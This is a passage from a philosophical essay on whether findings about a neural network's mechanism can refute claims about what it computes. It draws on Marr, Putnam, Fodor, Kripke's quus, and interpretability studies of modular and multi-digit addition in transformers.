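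People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must store eye position and not just infer it from what they see. In a model by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, which Egan discusses, the store is a network whose units all feed back into one another and which has a continuous line of stable states. Each new signal pushes the network off the line, and it settles at another point on it, which represents the new position. No single unit or group smaller than the whole network represents a position. Egan uses this as a counterexample to Kaplan, because the function's output doesn't correspond to any part of the mechanism.

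Shagrir and Bechtel emphasize that the position of the eyes is the integral of their velocity, and that the network also computes an integral. This match explains why the network integrates instead of, say, multiplying. If its input represents velocity and its output is supposed to represent position, the output will be correct only if the network integrates.

The match could fail in two ways. The signals might not stand for velocity and position, in which case the network would be keeping an accurate running total of the wrong thing, or the network might not integrate. Suppose its stored value leaked away, falling to 37% every 20 seconds. A stored position of 10 degrees would fade to 3.7 degrees in that time, and the eyes would drift noticeably in the dark. If the same loss took an hour, the stored value would be about 9.94 degrees after 20 seconds, and an experimenter could easily miss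 the drift. A researcher who traced the feedback between the units might still find the leak, and would then know that the network doesn't integrate exactly. The outside world can't make the match fail here the way spiky objects would, because velocity is by definition the rate at which position changes.

It is less clear how large a leak would count as a failure. Shagrir and Bechtel accept that the match is always approximate, so they too need something like a permitted error rate. The way researchers identified the function is also somewhat circular. They found velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, and inferred integration because, in the world, position is the integral of velocity. That is a sensible way to find a hypothesis, but it assumes the match, so it can't be evidence for the match.

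Rumana's *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience* raises the strongest objection to the whole reading, that it confuses a task with one of its solutions. Marr's formula for the retina describes one way to find edges, but engineers have others, and his formula misses some rounded edges and responds to glare. Rumana proposes that a mechanism suits a task if it satisfies the constraints on doing the task well, whether or not it computes the same function as anything in the world.

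Rumana's example is the barn owl, which can turn to face a sound in the dark to within a degree or two. It uses the difference between the times the sound reaches each ear. The owl's mechanism has ten working parts, while Rumana sketches a device with two microphones and a motor that would need only two parts. Rumana's partly speculative explanation is that the owl has to pass the information through a part of the brain that handles many other demands, and can only gradually change how it encodes the information. The task alone doesn't explain the extra parts. On this view, a slightly leaky integrator might suit its task well, since the eyes usually need to hold a position only briefly.

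### The mapping and the task

Rumana's objection shows that the question of what a system computes can be about the mapping, such as integration, or about the task the mapping serves, such as keeping track of the eyes. A complete account of the algorithm, including which numbers its inputs and outputs represent, tells us the mapping but not the task. The same network could keep track of how far a car has travelled if its input came from a speedometer, so someone who studied only the algorithm couldn't tell which task it was performing.

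Premise 3 of the immunity argument is appealing partly because of this ambiguity. An algorithm alone is never enough to identify a task, but the capability claims in premise 1 are about mappings, and the algorithm determines the mapping.

Claims about tasks need separate evidence. A slightly wrong mapping may still be good enough for the task, as with the leak, and a correct mapping may be useless for it. For example, a cash register that accurately added up the barcodes on goods instead of their prices would compute addition but get every bill wrong.

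## The argument that higher-level descriptions are autonomous

An algorithm determines which mapping a system computes, yet many philosophers hold that a description of what a system does can stand apart from the facts about how it does it. The usual word for this independence is autonomy. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, two American philosophers, made the classic case for it in the 1970s, when they argued that psychology would not turn out to be a branch of physics. Their arguments are the best support available for the immunity thesis, but "autonomy" can mean at least three things:

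- Autonomy of kinds means that the categories of a higher-level description, such as "money" or "adder", are not identical to any lower-level categories.
- Autonomy of explanation means that a higher-level explanation can stand without lower-level detail.
- Autonomy of evidence means that lower-level facts are no evidence for or against a higher-level claim.

The immunity thesis depends on autonomy of evidence. A defender who establishes only the other two kinds of autonomy still has to explain why a finding about mechanism couldn't show that a capability claim is false.

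### The peg and the board

Putnam (1975), in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life*, responds to a common fear that science will debunk the mind by showing that something mechanical explains everything people do. Putnam thinks this can't happen. The central example is a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch high. A cubical peg measuring fifteen-sixteenths of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, and that the peg's cross-section fits inside the square but not inside the circle. (From corner to corner, the cross-section measures about 1.33 inches.)

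A physicist could in principle treat the square peg as a lattice of atoms, compute every path it might take, and deduce that none leads through the round hole. Putnam thinks this deduction is either not an explanation or a terrible one. It conceals the geometry, and it relies on accidental details such as the position of a particular carbon atom, so it applies only to this peg. The geometrical explanation applies to any rigid peg and board with the right shapes, whatever their material, which is why Putnam calls it autonomous.

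Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. The peg's atoms affect whether it passes through the square hole, so citing them is not a mistake, as citing its colour would be. Similarly, chemists who identify the carcinogens in cigarettes help to explain why smokers get cancer, even if different cigarettes contain different carcinogens. Sober's objection makes it doubtful that higher-level explanations are the only good ones. But it is compatible with the more modest claim that they are good explanations even when they don't mention the atoms, which is all that autonomy of explanation requires.

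But Putnam's explanation assumes that the peg is rigid. If a materials scientist found that the peg was a gel soft enough to squeeze through the round hole, this fact about its microstructure would show that the explanation was false. McClamrock makes a similarly conditional claim in *Marr's Three Levels*, that if the higher-level processes occurred, they would account for the behaviour, whatever implemented them. Lower-level facts can help establish whether they did occur.

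Putnam's comparison with computers is also limited because it separates the program from the hardware but not the function from the program. He calls two systems functionally isomorphic when each state of one corresponds to a state of the other and the states follow in the same order. An electronic computer can be functionally isomorphic to one built from cogs, or to a team of clerks with pencils and paper. Such systems share a program as well as a mapping from inputs to outputs, so two machines that add by different algorithms would not be functionally isomorphic.

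### Money and Gresham's law

*Special Sciences* (Fodor 1974) argues that the kinds used in the special sciences, meaning all sciences other than basic physics, are autonomous. It opposes the view that these sciences all reduce to physics. Suppose economics has a law that situations of kind S<sub>1</sub> bring about situations of kind S<sub>2</sub>. A reduction to physics would need two "bridge laws", one linking S<sub>1</sub> to a physical kind P<sub>1</sub> and one linking S<sub>2</sub> to a physical kind P<sub>2</sub>, plus a physical law that P<sub>1</sub> brings about P<sub>2</sub>.

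Fodor's example is Gresham's law, often summarised as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people will spend that one and hoard the other. The argument runs as follows:

1. Economics reduces to physics only if a law of nature links each of its kinds, such as monetary exchange, to a physical kind.
2. Economics contains true generalisations about monetary exchanges. Gresham's law, if true, is one of them.
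3. Monetary exchanges have nothing interesting in common physically. Some involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills and some involve signing a cheque.
4. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list of alternatives, and such a list is very unlikely to be a physical kind. To be part of a law, it would also have to cover every form of money that could exist.
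5. Therefore economics probably does not reduce to physics.

Fodor accepts that every exchange of money is a physical event. He also concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, because a physical kind could match money exactly, though this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He expects psychology to be like economics in this respect, since machines without neurons might have the same psychological states as people. Addition is a simpler example, since a cash register, a child with a pencil, and a small network trained on modular addition (in which sums wrap round, like the hours on a clock) have little in common physically.

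The argument depends heavily on its first premise. People who argue this way often assume that a reductive explanation must identify the higher-level kind with a physical one, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports that some reductionists responded with accounts of reduction that allow for multiple realisation. Fodor himself thinks the main point of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws. A critic of the immunity thesis can accept all of this, including the autonomy of higher-level kinds.

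### What a mechanism can rule out

Multiple realisation gives much less support to autonomy of evidence. On Sober's account, the relation between lower-level and higher-level properties is many-to-one, which blocks inferences from function to mechanism. Premise 3 of the immunity argument would block inferences in the other direction, from mechanism to function.

Fodor's own replacement for the strict bridge laws makes this easier to see. It has the form

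S ↔ P<sub>1</sub> ∨ P<sub>2</sub> ∨ … ∨ P<sub>n</sub>

where ↔ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or". Let S be "adds two-digit numbers", and let each P be a mechanism that would do so. If a researcher finds that a network lacks P<sub>1</sub>, say the carrying method that children learn at school, the network may still have P<sub>2</sub>, so the finding doesn't refute the claim that it adds. However, a list can be very long and still leave things out. If the network's mechanism isn't on the list, the network doesn't add.

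No one could list every mechanism that can add, but a researcher can still test a given mechanism by working out which answers it would give and checking whether they are right often enough. There is no comparable check for jealousy or pain, two of Putnam's examples of psychological states. Claims about the mind may therefore be harder to refute with findings about mechanism than claims about addition are.

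Fodor writes that whether the physical descriptions of events have anything in common is often irrelevant to the truth of a generalisation about them, and to its "degree of confirmation". This doesn't support autonomy of evidence, because it makes only the variety of the realisations irrelevant, not every physical fact about them. The different chemistry of silver and paper makes no difference to Gresham's law, but an assay showing that the coins people were hoarding contained less silver than the ones they were spending would be evidence against it.

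Fodor also expects the laws of the special sciences to have exceptions, and lower-level sciences to explain those exceptions. For instance, people have lapses that physiologists can explain but psychologists find uninteresting. Someone who understands the mechanism may therefore be able to predict where a higher-level law will fail. A defender of the immunity thesis could reply that, for Fodor, a law can have exceptions and still be a law. A capability claim also allows exceptions, but only up to its permitted error rate.

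### Are neural networks just implementation?

Psychologists had a related dispute about neural networks in 1985. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a connectionist model of memory, a network of simple units in which each memory was spread across the strengths of many connections. John Morton's older model instead gave each word its own detector, called a logogen. Donald Broadbent responded to McClelland and Rumelhart in *A question of levels* (1985). According to their reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), Broadbent granted that memory is probably distributed but considered this a fact about implementation. They say he placed psychological theory at Marr's computational level and concluded that psychological experiments couldn't count for or against the model.

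Broadbent's position is the reverse of the immunity thesis. He denied that evidence about behaviour bears on claims about mechanism, while the immunity thesis holds that evidence about mechanism cannot refute a claim about what a system computes. Both assume that evidence about one level does not bear on claims about the other.

Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, where most psychological theories belong. Two sorting programs can return the same lists even if one slows down far more as the lists grow, and psychologists care about such differences in speed, difficulty and tolerance of noise. Rumelhart and McClelland's model was therefore a rival to Morton's at the same level. Facts about the hardware also mattered, because an algorithm that had to store more separate events than the brain has synapses, or needed more than about one serial step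 per millisecond, would be an implausible account of human memory.

Rumelhart and McClelland also considered a more sophisticated version of the objection. Perhaps Morton's model was like a program in Pascal, a language that people can read easily, and theirs was like the assembly code, the elementary machine instructions that the program compiles into. They answered that an exact match is guaranteed only if someone wrote the program in Pascal and then compiled it. Pascal programs compile into only a small fraction of the possible assembly programs, and the brain presumably has no compiler to guarantee a match. A language model has no such compiler either. Training adjusts its weights to improve its predictions, so an exact description of it in terms of columns and carries may not exist.

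They preferred a comparison with physics. Newtonian mechanics and quantum field theory make the same predictions in a wide range of situations, and Newton's theory is usually easier to use, but it fails in others. Physicists know where it fails because they understand how the two theories are related. In the same way, logogens might be useful approximations to what a network does. Morton's model requires a definite number of logogens for each word, whereas a distributed network could contain the equivalent of half a logogen.

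Putnam had used Newton for a similar purpose. Kepler discovered that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and Newton showed that this happens because the force on the planet points towards the sun. Physicists have since replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, but they still explain Kepler's law in Newton's way, because Newton's laws are approximately true. A higher-level theory can therefore remain a good explanation after a more fundamental theory has shown that it is not exactly right. The example supports the autonomy of higher-level explanations, but it also shows that lower-level findings can be evidence against a higher-level theory.

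Rumelhart and McClelland wrote mostly about approximate descriptions of procedures, not of functions, but they did say that an algorithm must compute the function specified at the computational level "at least roughly". A capability claim has to specify how roughly by stating the permitted error rate.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argues that to predict what a system does, we can use the highest level that has an exact description and ignore the levels below it. An ordinary computer program describes a computer's behaviour exactly, so a programmer can ignore how the machine implements it. In the networks Smolensky has in mind, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and only the units follow exact laws. A description in terms of concepts and rules is therefore a rough approximation, at least for intuitive processes such as fluent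 speech. Exact prediction requires a description of the units, but not of their physical implementation.

Smolensky offers this as a hypothesis about the mind, so it doesn't show that any particular network adds only approximately. Mohsenvand's worksheet system does have an exact higher-level description, so anyone can predict its sums without knowing the weights. But establishing that the description is exact took an exhaustive check and a proof.

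### Mechanistic chauvinism and auxiliary oversight

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply a similar argument to language models. They define mechanistic chauvinism as the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, even when the model performs as well as people or better. For example, they think it would be wrong to deny that a model is competent at addition because it has learned a general algorithm that differs somewhat from the human one. They also criticize linguists who dismiss language models' grasp of syntax because the models lack the architecture those linguists attribute to humans.

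Some would object that human cognition is the right standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a starting point, but not as a list of requirements. Their point is good because, as Fodor's list of alternatives shows, a system that lacks one mechanism may still perform the function.

This doesn't commit them to the immunity thesis. They set aside facts about physical implementation but treat the algorithm as relevant, because competence depends on whether the model has learned a robust, general strategy. In an earlier version of the paper, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, since it couldn't apply the table to new cases. This objection doesn't depend on whether people use such a table.

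They also describe the opposite kind of case, in which a model fails at a task despite having the relevant competence. Auxiliary oversight is their name for overlooking this possibility. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions, and distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can hide it:

- A test may demand an unrelated skill. Hu and Frank found that language models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better English, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", than when the researchers simply compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence.
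- A model may have too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf ran a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to say whether glow sticks or jars were too big in a sentence about making lamps, and it preferred the wrong answer after a few repetitions but the right one after more.
- Another process may interfere. A network can contain a general circuit for modular addition and still get new sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier in training have not yet faded.

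In the last case, a sceptic could say that the network's competence is fragile. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers can isolate the general circuit from the process that interferes with it. They recommend using interpretability for this, since it may show whether a model that fails lacks a competent circuit or has one that something else is suppressing.

Anyone who accepts this recommendation has to give up autonomy of evidence. If H is the claim that a model is competent at addition, and E is the presence of an intact adding circuit, probability theory requires that

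if P(H | E) > P(H), then P(H | not E) < P(H)

provided that E is neither certain nor impossible. If the presence of the circuit would make competence more likely, its absence must make competence less likely. Failing to find the circuit is weaker evidence than its absence would be, because the researchers may have missed it.

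## Two algorithms for one function: networks that add on a clock face

The immunity thesis is easiest to defend when every possible input has been tested, which can be done for modular addition. This kind of addition works like a clock face, on which three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, the modulus. If a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, there are only p² pairs to add, so a researcher can test them all.

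### A test with no gaps

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network has one input token for each number from 0 to 112, plus an equals sign, so there are 12,769 possible addition problems and it cannot take larger numbers as input. This limit is part of the task and was set before anyone saw the network's answers.

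The researchers trained the network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on most of the others, as a network that had memorised its examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

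The loss at the end of training shows that the network made no mistakes on the test pairs, a possibility that "nearly 100%" leaves open. The loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. If the network gives a wrong answer, q is at most one half, and that pair adds at least 0.69 to the total. Averaged over roughly 8,900 test pairs, one mistake would produce a loss of about 0.00008. The reported test loss was 0.00000024, so the network must have got every pair right. Its outputs alone therefore establish that it adds modulo 113 without error.

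### The clock

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network does it. It represents each number as a point on a circle. The number a becomes (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go round the circle once in order, as on a clock. With k = 2, each step is twice as long, so they go round twice.

To add two numbers on a circle, it is enough to add their angles. Full turns make no difference to the position, which takes care of the remainder. The network has only the coordinates of the points, not the angles, but it can get the coordinates of the sum by multiplying sines and cosines:

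cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc

If p is prime, the score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the nearest wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies. These scores peak together only at the right answer.

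The evidence for this account is strong. The vectors for the input numbers vary almost entirely at six frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely follow a wave with a single frequency. These regularities might have been a by-product of something else, so the researchers also tried ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so whatever else the network contained was making its answers slightly worse.

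### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the clock algorithm and found an alternative. They used a modulus of 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights they had fixed. The clock algorithm relies on attention to multiply its inputs, but attention with fixed weights can only add the two input vectors.

Adding the vectors and halving the result gives the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. It usually lies inside the circle, where the toppings of a pizza would be. Its coordinates are

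cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint contains information about a + b, but at half the required angle. The factor in front can also be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, and an MLP can compute them easily. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t. Taking the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates and subtracting the second from the first therefore gives approximately

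|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))

Doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The last step is the same as in the clock, and the score for c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. The factor is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The right answer then still has the highest score, but only by a small margin.

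To check which formula fitted the network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time and removed the rest of the input vectors. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured whether a small change to the first input vector affects the scores in the same way as a small change to the second, as it should if the network just adds the vectors. This measure of symmetry was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the ordinary one.

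### Six plus three, modulo seven

The sum 6 + 3 modulo 7 is 2. With k = 1, each step round the circle is about 51 degrees, so 6 is at 309 degrees and 3 is at 154. Their angles add up to 463 degrees, or 103 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The angles of 6 and 3 are 154 degrees apart, so the pizza algorithm's factor is only 0.22. With k = 2, they are 51 degrees apart and the factor is 0.90.

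| Possible answer | Clock, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 | Pizza, both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.81 | −0.86 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **0.22** | **0.90** | **1.12** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.81 | −0.86 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.20 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.20 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

Both algorithms give the correct answer, 2. With one frequency, 2 scores 0.38 higher than the nearest wrong answer in the clock algorithm and 0.08 higher in the pizza algorithm. Adding a second frequency raises the pizza algorithm's margin to 0.76.

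The trained networks show the same pattern. The pizza network got 32.8% of all sums right with only one circle left, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six. The clock network needed only three circles to get 100%.

### What a complete test settles

Once researchers have checked every sum, learning that one network uses the clock algorithm and another the pizza algorithm can't refute the claim that both add modulo 59. Researchers can establish that claim without explaining how the networks add. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study, but these networks also got every held-out sum right. The explanations of the clock and the pizza also have gaps. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues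 did not explain how the MLP produces the values their algorithm requires.

If an account of the mechanism conflicts with a complete test, it is the account that has to change. Suppose a researcher concludes that a network trained with a modulus of 12 uses the pizza formula. The numbers 1 and 7 are exactly opposite each other on a 12-hour clock, and they remain opposite at every odd frequency, so those frequencies contribute nothing. At every even frequency, 2 and 8 occupy the same position and get the same score. The formula therefore leaves 2 and 8 tied as answers to 1 + 7, and there are similar ties for 12 of the 144 possible sums. If the network nevertheless got all 144 right, the researcher should conclude that the formula had left something out. (A prime modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs.)

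The same applies to memorisation. A table of 12,769 correct answers computes addition modulo 113. Millière and Rathkopf argued that a table of sums isn't competent at addition because it can't be applied to new cases, but addition modulo 113 has no cases outside this table.

The immunity thesis is therefore right about these networks, but not for the reason premise 3 gives. Findings about mechanism can't overturn the capability claim because the outputs have already settled it. The algorithm still has a bearing on the function, since before anyone had tested the modulus-12 network, the pizza formula would have been a good reason to expect mistakes on particular sums.

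### Noise and damage

A complete test of a network covers only the network as it was during the test. Suppose a disturbance later adds 0.1 to the score for 3 in the modulus-7 example. For 6 + 3, the one-frequency clock still outputs 2, but the one-frequency pizza now outputs 3. The pizza still outputs 2 for 5 + 4, because 5 and 4 are next to each other on the circle and the factor is 0.90.

Marr had this kind of difference in mind when he said that algorithms pushed to their limits fail in different ways. It also appeared when Zhong and colleagues reduced their networks to one circle. The pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

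Networks can also differ in this way when they run the same algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and varied how evenly training spread the learning signal across neurons. Ordinary training produced a circuit that effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Equalising the signal raised this to 254. They then deleted neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the most harm. Accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the concentrated circuit and after 61 in the distributed one. However, the concentrated circuit learned subtraction faster, in 640 passes through the data instead of 1,540, largely by using its spare neurons.

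The claim "this network gets at least half its sums right after losing any 30 neurons" is therefore false of the concentrated network and may be true of the distributed one. There are roughly 10<sup>39</sup> ways to remove 30 neurons from 256, so testing them all is impossible. Knowing how the circuit is laid out is therefore useful for judging claims about damaged networks in a way that it wasn't for the intact network.

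Ordinary testing was enough to show that the intact networks also differed slightly in accuracy. On average, the concentrated network got 99.8% of the held-out sums right and the other got 97.6%, so only the concentrated network would pass if the permitted error rate were 1%.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem implies that the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number below 91. For example, 10 is the only such number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

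A prime modulus can't be split up like this, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. In the modulus-7 example, k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and k = 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 gets a positive score from both. The clock and the pizza both narrow down the answer this way, because the pizza's extra factor changes the size of the scores but not their signs. McCracken and colleagues compare the two algorithms to programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their place in different ways.

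They also place their abstract algorithm at Marr's computational level, which seems mistaken. Combining several partial answers is a way of adding, and a memorised table would compute the same function without combining any. Their algorithm fits better at the algorithmic level, as a less detailed description than the clock or the pizza.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed clock network, the signals reaching the MLP's neurons formed the same flat disc as in the pizza network, and the neurons responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle. The researchers conclude that both designs run the same algorithm and that the pure clock does not arise naturally. Their statistics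 do not fit this conclusion neatly, because the two designs differed slightly but significantly in where their neurons responded most, and strongly on Zhong and colleagues' measure of symmetry.

Sager and colleagues still treat the pizza as a separate computation and report that their networks do not use it. The two results may be compatible, because Sager and colleagues' networks receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with this design lack the pizza's dependence on a − b.

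Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm, a question that may have no exact answer. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule captures the ordinary idea. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 21 and 6, one version divides 21 by 6 and keeps the remainder, 3. Another subtracts 6 from 21 three times and also reaches 3. These look like different algorithms, but on a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls such judgements subjective and describes two extremes, counting every program as its own algorithm or counting all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm. The second would make multiple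 realisation by different algorithms impossible by definition.

The number of algorithms researchers count can also depend on the mathematics they use to describe a network. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency at once, which suggested a different algorithm from the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was an effect of measuring the wrong waves. If each number is relabelled as a power of some fixed number, multiplying becomes adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 6 is 3<sup>3</sup> and 5 is 3<sup>5</sup>, so 6 × 5 is 3<sup>8</sup>, which is 2. Under this relabelling, a network trained to multiply modulo 113 uses a few clean frequencies, much like the clock algorithm. A full-sized language model may also use one method for tasks that look different. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B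 reuses one addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months and weekdays.

Counting the clock and the pizza as one algorithm or two does not change whether the networks add, because the completed test gives the same result either way. The level of detail in a description does matter for predicting failures. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem description leaves out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so someone who knew only that description could not predict that noise would cause errors in 6 + 3 before 5 + 4.

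## Why finite tests leave the function open and how a mechanism can settle it

Nanda and colleagues' network accepts only 12,769 different sums, so a researcher can check them all. Checking every sum is impractical for ordinary addition, because eight-digit numbers alone form 8.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> ordered pairs, and a computer that tried a million of them every second would need more than 250 years. Testers can check only a sample, and any sample fits many functions besides addition. An algorithm determines the output for every input, including sums that nobody has tried. This is the main reason to reject premise 3 of the immunity argument.

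### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. This person answers "125" to 68 + 57, and a sceptic objects that the answer should be 5. The sceptic suggests that the person has always used "+" to mean quus, which Kripke defines like this:

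- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that Kripke's sceptic grants that the person remembers everything and calculates perfectly, and asks what fact could make it true that they meant plus. The sceptic's question is therefore not about how anyone could find out what the person meant. Someone testing an AI system has a more ordinary problem, because there is a fact about what the network would output for 68 + 57 and the tester hasn't tried it.

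Barman and colleagues apply the quus problem to language models, arguing that even a test on deliberately unfamiliar inputs can't show that a model has acquired a rule, because it only adds more cases to a finite list. They recommend testing separately whether a model can turn a word problem into a general formula and whether it can apply the formula to new numbers. This may reveal more about where a model goes wrong, but their 214 word problems are also a finite list, so the same argument applies to their test.

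Finite tests are still good evidence for many capability claims, because such claims allow some errors. If a network gets 1,000 random sums right, its error rate on sums drawn the same way is probably below 0.3%. A network that computed quus would fail a random test of eight-digit sums immediately. The functions that are hard to rule out with random tests are those that differ from addition only on rare inputs.

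### A network that checks four columns for a carry

Suppose a network adds eight-digit numbers by computing each digit of the answer from that digit's column and the four columns to its right. If those four columns by themselves produce a carry, the network adds it. Otherwise it adds no carry.

This goes wrong when one column adds up to 10 or more and the next four columns to its left each add up to exactly 9. The carry passes through all four and arrives in a column where the network has assumed that there is none. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and 10 add up to 9. The pattern can start in any of the four rightmost columns, and a single sum has room for it only once, so the chance of a wrong answer is about

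4 × 0.45 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> = 0.00018

or 1.8 in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 random sums include at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − 0.00018)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.16

or roughly one in six. Five times out of six, the network would pass the test with full marks. A tester would need about 16,600 random sums to have a 95% chance of finding the fault.

A researcher who traced the circuit could find it with two sums:

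- 51,238,246 + 24,161,757 = 75,400,003
- 51,238,246 + 24,161,753 = 75,399,999

The questions differ only in the units column, but the correct answers have different hundred-thousands digits, 4 and 3. If no information about the units reaches the part of the network that produces the hundred-thousands digit, the network must produce the same digit both times, so at least one of its answers is wrong.

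This argument doesn't depend on what the network does with the four columns it uses, or on what any of its activations represent. But the researcher must rule out every other route the information could take. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that each attention head in an addition network concentrated on only three adjacent digits, too few for a long carry. Yet networks with more than three heads added effectively, so a limit on one head need not limit the whole network.

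A sensible tester would include long carries on purpose and find this fault in minutes. But the tester would have to guess in advance which kinds of sum might go wrong, and few people would think to test for quus.

### Long carries in real networks

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a real network with a similar fault. It had one layer and three attention heads, and it added five-digit numbers by writing the answer from left to right. For each middle digit of the answer, one head handled the two digits in that column. Another detected whether the next column to the right added up to 9 or produced a carry, and the third detected whether the column after that produced a carry. They tested this account by ablation but did not confirm by experiment how the MLP combines the three results.

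This rule works for 45 + 55 but not for 445 + 555, where a carry from the units has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9. The network uses the hundreds and tens columns to produce the thousands digit, and because both add up to 9, it adds no carry. Quirke and Barez report that they predicted from their analysis that the network would get a rare kind of sum wrong, and that experiments confirmed this.

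They could have found this fault without looking inside the network. They had already listed the steps any addition algorithm must perform and identified long carries as the hardest, and their graphs of the training loss were noisy for these sums. If the network used the same rule for every digit, it would get about 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong, so a test of 1,000 sums would almost certainly reveal the problem. Studying the mechanism explained which sums fail and why.

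The follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024; earlier titled *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*), reports that the old network was 99% accurate, which fits that estimate. It also reports that the network answered 555 + 446 with 0901. The correct answer is 1001, and the rule published in 2023 implies 0001. The rule may therefore have been right that the network would get this sum wrong, but wrong about the answer it would give.

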